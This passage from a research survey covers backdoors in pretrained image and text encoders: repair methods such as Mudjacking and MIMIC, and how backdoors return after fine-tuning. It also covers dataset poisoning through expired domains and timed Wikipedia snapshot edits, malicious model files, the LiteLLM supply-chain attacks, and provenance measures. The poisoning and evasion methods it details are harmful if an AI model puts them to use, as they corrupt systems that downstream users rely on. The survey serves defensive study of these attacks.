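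SSL-Cleanse is weakest at detection. Its results on 1,200 encoders imply that it found 450 of the 600 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones. An encoder that passes is not repaired, because there is no pattern to train on, so a quarter of the backdoored encoders would have kept their backdoors. False alarms matter less here than for a method that only detects backdoors. If repairing a clean encoder lowers accuracy about as much as repairing a backdoored one, the user loses about one percentage point and can keep the encoder.

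### An image on which the backdoor has worked

Sometimes a user first notices a backdoor when the system makes a mistake, such as reading a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) presents a repair for this situation. The user sends the encoder's provider the misclassified image $x_b$ and a correctly classified image $x_r$ of the same class. The provider also needs a collection of clean, unlabelled images.

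Mudjacking first locates the trigger. It covers one part of $x_b$ at a time and measures how much this changes the similarity between the embeddings of $x_b$ and $x_r$. The pixels with the most influence are probably the trigger, $t$. It then trains a patched encoder $h'$, starting from the faulty encoder $h$, to minimise

$$L=-s\big(h'(x_b),h'(x_r)\big)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{avg}_x\, s\big(h'(x),h(x)\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{avg}_x\, s\big(h'(x\oplus t),h'(x)\big)$$

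where $s$ is cosine similarity and the averages run over the clean images and $x_r$. The first term fixes the reported mistake, the second preserves ordinary embeddings, and the third teaches the encoder to ignore the trigger on any image. It is close to BadEncoder's method run in reverse.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
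| BadEncoder, small encoder | 99.8% | 2.4% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| BadEncoder, OpenAI's CLIP | 99.9% | 0.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| CorruptEncoder, images only | 94.3% | 1.6% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| Carlini and Terzis, poisoned captions | 98.2% | 5.0% | 51.5% | 49.3% |

Mudjacking also repaired text encoders attacked with two methods that tie trigger words to fixed vectors. The attacks' success rates fell to between 17% and 24%, about how often a clean two-class model makes mistakes.

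Much of the repair's effect comes from the third term. Without it, the attack's success rate in the first test was 26.5%. Fine-tuning the encoder only to match the two reported images left the rate at 40.6%, because that mainly corrects the encoder's output for one picture, and the attacker can put the sticker on another.

Users who can't alter the encoder might try to repair only their own classifier. Liu and colleagues added the misclassified image, with its correct label, to the classifier's training data. The attack's success rate fell to 0.4%, but only 11% of triggered images got the right label. The classifier had learned to avoid the attacker's label but usually gave another wrong one. With Mudjacking, 73% of triggered images got the right label.

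Mudjacking assumes that the trigger is localised, so these tests don't cover a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It also pastes the recovered trigger in the same position on every training image. When the attacker's backdoor worked at any position, the attack still succeeded 41.4% of the time after the repair. A version that varied the trigger's position reduced this to 3.5%, and it should be the default for stickers on real signs, which can appear anywhere in the frame. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a malicious user could damage an encoder by sending false reports.

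### Models that relapsed after repair

Han et al. and Liu et al. measured the success of a repair on classifiers that used the repaired encoder to produce embeddings, but many users would also fine-tune the encoder. Jin et al. tested the effect of fine-tuning after repair, using their own Poison-then-Hide attack with a ResNet-50 encoder and aerial photographs.

They tried MIMIC, MARTINI and fine-pruning. Fine-pruning removes the units that respond least to clean images, because these may contain a backdoor, then normally fine-tunes the model to recover accuracy. It had done moderately well against BadEncoder, with attack success rates of 6.7% in Liu and colleagues' test and 21% on average in Han and colleagues', but it lowered accuracy by five to seven points. MARTINI reconstructs triggered images and retrains the model on them with correct labels.

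Han and colleagues designed MIMIC to learn from the suspect encoder without needing any other encoder. Jin and colleagues used a version that relies on a clean reference encoder. They ran it once with a clean reference and once with a pruned model instead, presumably because most users have no encoder they know to be clean.

| Repair | When applied | Success rate after repair | Success rate after clean fine-tuning |
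|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01% (as released) | 87.1% |
| Fine-pruning | Before the user's fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | After it | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Before | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Before | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | After | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | Unclear | 99.9% | 81.5% |

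When an encoder is repaired before fine-tuning, testing it immediately after the repair can be misleading. The attacker had already suppressed the backdoor before release, so a success rate of 0.3% after MIMIC is no improvement. The final rates are the useful comparison, and MIMIC lowered them considerably, to 19.9% or 47.5% instead of 87.1%. The 47.5% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 73%.

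Even the 0.3% for MIMIC applied after fine-tuning is suspicious. An accurate classifier that ignored the trigger would score about 2% on this task. The much lower score suggests that the repair damaged the classifier, but Jin and colleagues don't report its accuracy at that point. If it was damaged, the user would have to fine-tune again, and fine-tuning again partly restored the backdoor.

Fine-pruning shows the same problem more clearly. Applying it to the finished classifier reduced the attack's success rate to 20.1%, but accuracy fell from 92.9% to 61.7%, which is too low to be useful. Extra training restored accuracy to 92.4% but also raised the attack's success rate to 47.6%.

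MARTINI failed against this attack from the start, so its result isn't a relapse. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 62.0%, and the trigger still worked on nearly every image. Jin and colleagues describe the starting point as a fine-tuned model, but its accuracy and success rate match those they give for the attacker's model before concealment, so this test may have been easier or harder than the others. Either way, 81.5% is close to the rate without any repair.

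Poison-then-Hide is an unusually hard test because its designers built the backdoor to return when the encoder is fine-tuned, and a repair might hold much better against BadEncoder. But *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) lists another attack of this kind for CLIP-type models, Dormant Backdoor, and judges existing defences, including CleanCLIP, insufficiently effective in practice. CLIP-Inspector's repair did work on CLIP models attacked with Poison-then-Hide, but Jin and colleagues report the attack's success rate only immediately after the repair.

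A user should therefore test a repair again after the last round of training, on the model they will deploy. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate, so the best available substitute is to scan the finished classifier again with a method that can find faint patterns as well as patches. The user has to repeat the test after any further training.

### Repairing or replacing the encoder

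Repair takes much less computation than pretraining. CleanCLIP fine-tuned the model on 100,000 pairs for ten passes, about 0.5% of the 192 million pairs it had processed in its original training. But the firm could instead download a different encoder at almost no cost. It would then have to train a new classifier, but Liu and colleagues warn that users of a patched encoder may also need to retrain because the embeddings change.

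Replacement also compares well on risk. Suppose the suspect encoder has a backdoor with probability $p$, a share $u$ of backdoors survive the repair, and the replacement has a backdoor with probability $q$. Replacement is safer if

$$q< p\,u$$

If a scanner's alarm has raised $p$ to 5%, and one public encoder in 1,000 is bad, repair is safer than replacement only if fewer than 2% of backdoors survive it. None of these experiments supports a figure that low for an unknown attack. As with reference encoders, the replacement should come from a different provider and, if possible, have different training data.

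The version of MIMIC that worked best in Jin and colleagues' tests needed a clean reference encoder. As with the Platonic Representation Defense, a user who has such an encoder could often build on it instead of repairing the suspect one.

Repair makes more sense when no good substitute exists or when switching is expensive. A company with a billion stored embeddings in an image search system would have to embed every picture again if it switched encoders, whereas Mudjacking is designed to leave ordinary embeddings unchanged. Providers have the strongest reason to repair, because one patch to an encoder they run as an online service reaches every client at once. People who downloaded the weights will keep the backdoor until they install the new version.

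## Observations of public datasets, published encoders and their records

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results don't show whether an outsider could get poisoned pictures into a real dataset, or whether anyone has released a backdoored encoder. The evidence on both questions comes from measurements of public datasets and model-sharing sites.

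### Datasets distributed as links

Most large public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a picture changes after the maintainers compile the list, later users get the new picture with the old caption.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply change the images that public datasets link to by buying expired domain names. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and serve any picture at the old addresses. The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced those that had expired. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

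That share is about 41,000 images, close to the upper estimate of the number needed to backdoor an encoder trained on as much data as CLIP. One person could control that many by buying the domains that host them. The attacker still couldn't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

The table shows how exposed five of the datasets were. The last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
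|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

For the $1,000 figure, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Even the lowest value, 0.01%, matches the poisoning rate in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments.

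Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

An attacker who buys expired domains that once hosted a dataset's images can affect only people who download the images after the purchase. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests. They found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error.

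The researchers also tested whether poisoning works when an attacker can change images but not their captions. They chose ten ImageNet classes that appeared in the captions of buyable images, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave the targeted photograph the attacker's label 60% of the time. This dataset was about 27 times as large as the largest in the earlier poisoned-caption experiments, so the result is the best evidence that poisoning can work at the scale of the original CLIP. But the researchers trained only one model, and they targeted single photographs, so a trigger might still need many more images.

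Encoders trained on images from public lists of URLs are the most exposed to this attack. They include many of the models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. OpenAI never published the list it used for its own CLIP, so an attacker can't look up which domains to buy. DINOv3's images came from Instagram, so buying an expired domain gives an attacker no control over them.

### Signs of earlier attacks, and how maintainers responded

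Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In CC3M, they found only one such domain with more than ten images, and it belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. They would probably have noticed a large, careless attack, but they might have missed a small one spread over many domains. Their search of LAION-400M ended in 2022, so it does not cover later changes.

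The main defence is to publish a hash of each picture along with its link, so that a downloader can discard any picture that has changed. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and the LAION lists, added hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check the hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

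Checking hashes discards many usable images because most changes are harmless. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A user who requires exact matches therefore loses about 60% of the images that are still available. A looser comparison would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass it. Hash checks also don't detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainers compiled the list.

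Researchers still download datasets from lists of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of one such list, DataComp, under way in April 2026. *Theia* (2026) had to download pictures of disasters from a list of links, and guarded against dead links and error pages saved as images. Its software confirmed that each file was complete, but not that it was the picture originally listed. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids relying on links by storing copies of its images, which is easier when nobody holds the copyright.

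The LAION lists have also changed, in this case because researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Its maintainers then released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. They removed 2,236 links and kept about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the original release is no longer available. Removing the links was right, but someone auditing an older encoder now can't easily obtain the exact list used to train it.

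### Wikipedia snapshots and text encoders

Text encoders have a related weakness. More than 75% of the words in BERT's training data came from English Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but model developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. An edit that is present when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot even after volunteers undo it.

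The process copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous one. If the process reached an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour, and about a third of malicious edits last longer than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot if Wikipedia did nothing to limit the attacker's editing. In practice, Wikipedia would block an account long before it edited that many articles, but a poisoning attack needs far fewer.

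They propose holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. They estimate that this would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait.

### An accidental trigger in CC3M

Huang and colleagues ran their outlier filter on CC3M with no poison added and looked at the highest-scoring images. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the images, roughly three times the poisoning rate that was enough to create a backdoor in their experiments.

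Researchers tested whether CLIP models had learned a cake as a trigger by searching for a pattern that pulls any image's embedding towards the cake's caption. Adding the recovered pattern to ImageNet test images redirected 92.38% of them on a model the researchers had trained on CC3M, and 98.92% on a published OpenCLIP model.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear that the models learned the cake as a trigger. As a control, the team ran the same search twice for "a photo of great white shark", and those patterns worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of images. But the shark searches started from random values, while the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, which gave it a clear advantage. A fairer control would have started from a photograph of a shark. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on CC12M, a different dataset, and the count of 798 applies only to CC3M.

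The finding still shows that an attacker could have got pictures into the training data, since hundreds of near-identical pictures with the same caption entered a widely used dataset and nobody removed them before training. Regardless of who created those pictures, anyone who knows about the cake pattern could also try it on systems built with the published model.

The series of age icons does not show intent. The captions correctly describe the pictures, and a stock-image seller who uploads one icon for every age would produce the same files. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies that no one can tell an innocent series from a planted one using the dataset alone. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as a record of who uploaded the pictures and why.

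### Harmful files on model hubs

Attackers have uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face. Many models there are saved in pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Opening such a file can run those instructions, so an attacker can take over the user's computer before the model processes any images.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports a scan of more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face. The scan found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some stole passwords and access keys, and others gave the attacker remote control of the computer. These are minimum counts, because a scanner finds only what it can recognise. Hugging Face's own scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden operations. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete.

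All 100 cases involved harmful code. The scan did not test whether any model's learned weights contained a backdoor, so one in 7,700 is not an estimate of how many encoders are backdoored. The safetensors format stores weights as plain numbers, so opening a file doesn't run code from it. Using only that format protects users well against malicious pickle files, but not against a BadEncoder-style backdoor, which is itself a set of numbers and would load normally.

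### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers can also compromise the software that people use to run models. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool for connecting programs to language models.

In March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. These collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers appear to have bypassed the project's normal release process, probably with credentials stolen through a compromised security scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, whereas Willison (2026) relays a count of 46,996 in 46 minutes. Both figures imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mainly about how long the files were available.

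The October attack on LiteLLM began with a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file containing the key but didn't cancel the key. An attacker used it to gain control of the project's code repositories and release a malicious version, 1.107.0, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in around two hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

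Both attacks stole credentials. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analyse malicious code, not altered model weights, in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. Briglia and colleagues cite LiteLLM as a parallel to their architectural backdoors. The parallel is fair as far as distribution goes, since users in both cases trust a file because of where it came from.

The incidents also suggest how an attacker could tamper with a published encoder. If an encoder's developer had installed the malicious version, the stolen secrets might have included the key to the developer's Hugging Face account. The attacker could then have replaced the encoder with a backdoored one under the developer's name. There is no evidence that this happened, but PyPI describes attackers using stolen keys in this way to compromise one software package after another.

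### No confirmed case of a backdoored encoder in use

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately backdooring a pretrained encoder that other people then used in a real system. The closest cases are demonstrations. Shen and colleagues uploaded labelled examples to Hugging Face in 2021. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security altered a language model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter.

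The large number of research papers on attacks doesn't help estimate how often real attacks occur. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own count of published attacks on robots, which reflects what researchers have studied.

How much the lack of cases tells us depends on how likely a real one would be to come to light. If there are $n$ backdoored encoders in use, and each has an independent chance $d$ of public discovery, then

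$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-d)^n$$

If half of such encoders became publicly known, the chance of hearing about none of five would be about 3%. If only 1% did, the chance of hearing about none of fifty would be about 61%.

For encoders, $d$ is probably low. Users of LiteLLM noticed the March malware quickly, and PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. A backdoored encoder is harder to notice because it makes occasional mistakes that look like any others, without stealing files or contacting an unfamiliar server, and few users run a scanner. So the lack of cases is good evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious damage, but weak evidence against a few attacks with subtle effects.

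There is also reason to think that real attacks are rare. Criminals can use stolen cloud keys within hours, but a backdoored encoder is useful to them only if somebody builds a suitable system on it and they can get the trigger into that system. A thief would therefore usually choose the keys, though a government or a competitor with one particular target might choose the encoder.

### What providers disclose about their training data

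Scanning can't establish whether an encoder is safe, so users rely partly on records of how its provider made it. Leading providers disclose very different amounts of information. OpenAI, Google and Meta describe the data behind CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 only in outline, so outsiders can't check the individual training images.

OpenCLIP names the public datasets its models were trained on, so outsiders can search them for suspicious entries. Huang and colleagues could connect the birthday cakes to a published model only because this information was available. Naming the datasets helps against the web contributor. It helps less against a dishonest provider, who could name a respectable dataset and train on something else, and it doesn't help against a republisher who alters the weights later.

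### Signatures and bills of materials

A signature can help users detect whether a republisher has altered a model. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if any file has changed. Users still have to know whose signature to expect, because a republisher can sign an altered copy under another name.

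In the March LiteLLM incident, the attackers bypassed the usual release process. PyPI now recommends signed records that tie each release to that process, which would let users notice such a bypass. But in the October incident, LiteLLM says, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was valid because the attacker controlled the system that produced it. An attacker who controlled an encoder's release pipeline could likewise publish a harmful encoder with a valid signature.

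A bill of materials lists the components in a product. Two common formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A complete bill for the traffic-sign firm's classifier would name the encoder, its version, any model it was adapted from, and the training data. This helps most after somebody discovers a problem. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, the firm could check in minutes whether its encoder was trained on it, instead of asking every supplier. A bill of materials therefore gives some help against the web contributor and a known bad republisher. But suppliers write these lists themselves, so a dishonest provider can leave things out.

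### The EU summary and NIST guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, which for most providers means the top 10% by amount of content. The template doesn't require them to list individual items.

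The rule may not cover most encoders. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than a set amount of computation and it can generate language, images or video. CLIP and DINOv3 produce embeddings, so they probably don't meet that test, though a vision-language model built on one of them could.

Where the rule applies, the summary mainly helps against the web contributor, because outsiders can see some of the sources and check whether those domains have changed owners. An attacker can use the same information to choose which domains to buy before the provider's next crawl. Providers have some reason to be honest because they could be fined for a false summary, but a general summary can't reveal 300 poisoned pictures. The rule doesn't address a republisher who secretly alters a finished model.

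The US standards agency, NIST, offers voluntary guidance. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers poisoned data and backdoored models, and recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes for users to check. Its 2024 guide to secure development of generative and other powerful models recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning and recording where data and models came from. The advice on data addresses the threat from web contributors, and the advice on integrity and provenance addresses the threat from republishers. A dishonest provider can ignore the guidance, and users can't independently tell whether it was followed.

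### Proving what data a model was trained on

Dishonest providers are the hardest to deal with because they write the records, so researchers are trying to replace providers' claims with proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the provider give an auditor the data, the training code and a series of saved copies of the model. The auditor repeats parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved copy to the next. A model normally fits data it has just seen unusually well, so the auditor can also test whether this holds for the data the provider says the model has just seen.

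Repeating part of the training run takes much less computation than repeating all of it, but it can miss a small change. If the auditor repeats 5% of the run and the provider cheated in only one part, the auditor has a 95% chance of never checking that part. Repeated training also gives slightly different weights on different hardware, so the auditor has to allow small differences, and the effect of a few poisoned pairs might be small enough to pass. The provider must also show the auditor the data, which many providers would refuse to do.

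A zero-knowledge proof avoids that disclosure by letting a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents one for a network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of only 16 images.

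OpenAI's CLIP went through its 400 million pairs 32 times in batches of 32,768, which is about 390,000 steps. Even at 15 minutes a step, the proof would take

$$390{,}000 \times 15\ \text{minutes} \approx 11\ \text{years}$$

and each of CLIP's steps is far larger than the ones in that test. Faster methods and parallel computing could shorten this a great deal, but in 2024 the technique was nowhere near practical for a large encoder. A cheaper option is to train on chips that sign a record of the code and data they used, which requires users to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware.

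A complete proof of training would rule out attacks like BadEncoder, in which someone edits the weights after honest training. It would also expose anyone who republished an encoder with altered weights, because those weights would no longer match the proof. It wouldn't stop a dishonest provider from putting poisoned images into the dataset and then training exactly as described.

A provider can combine the hashes of all its training items into one short published value, called a Merkle root, and later prove that a given item was included. For 400 million items, such a proof needs about 29 hashes, since $\log_2(400{,}000{,}000)\approx 28.6$. If the list is sorted, the provider can also prove that an item was absent. After an attack on a website came to light, users could ask whether the known poisoned files were in their encoder's training data and check the answer.
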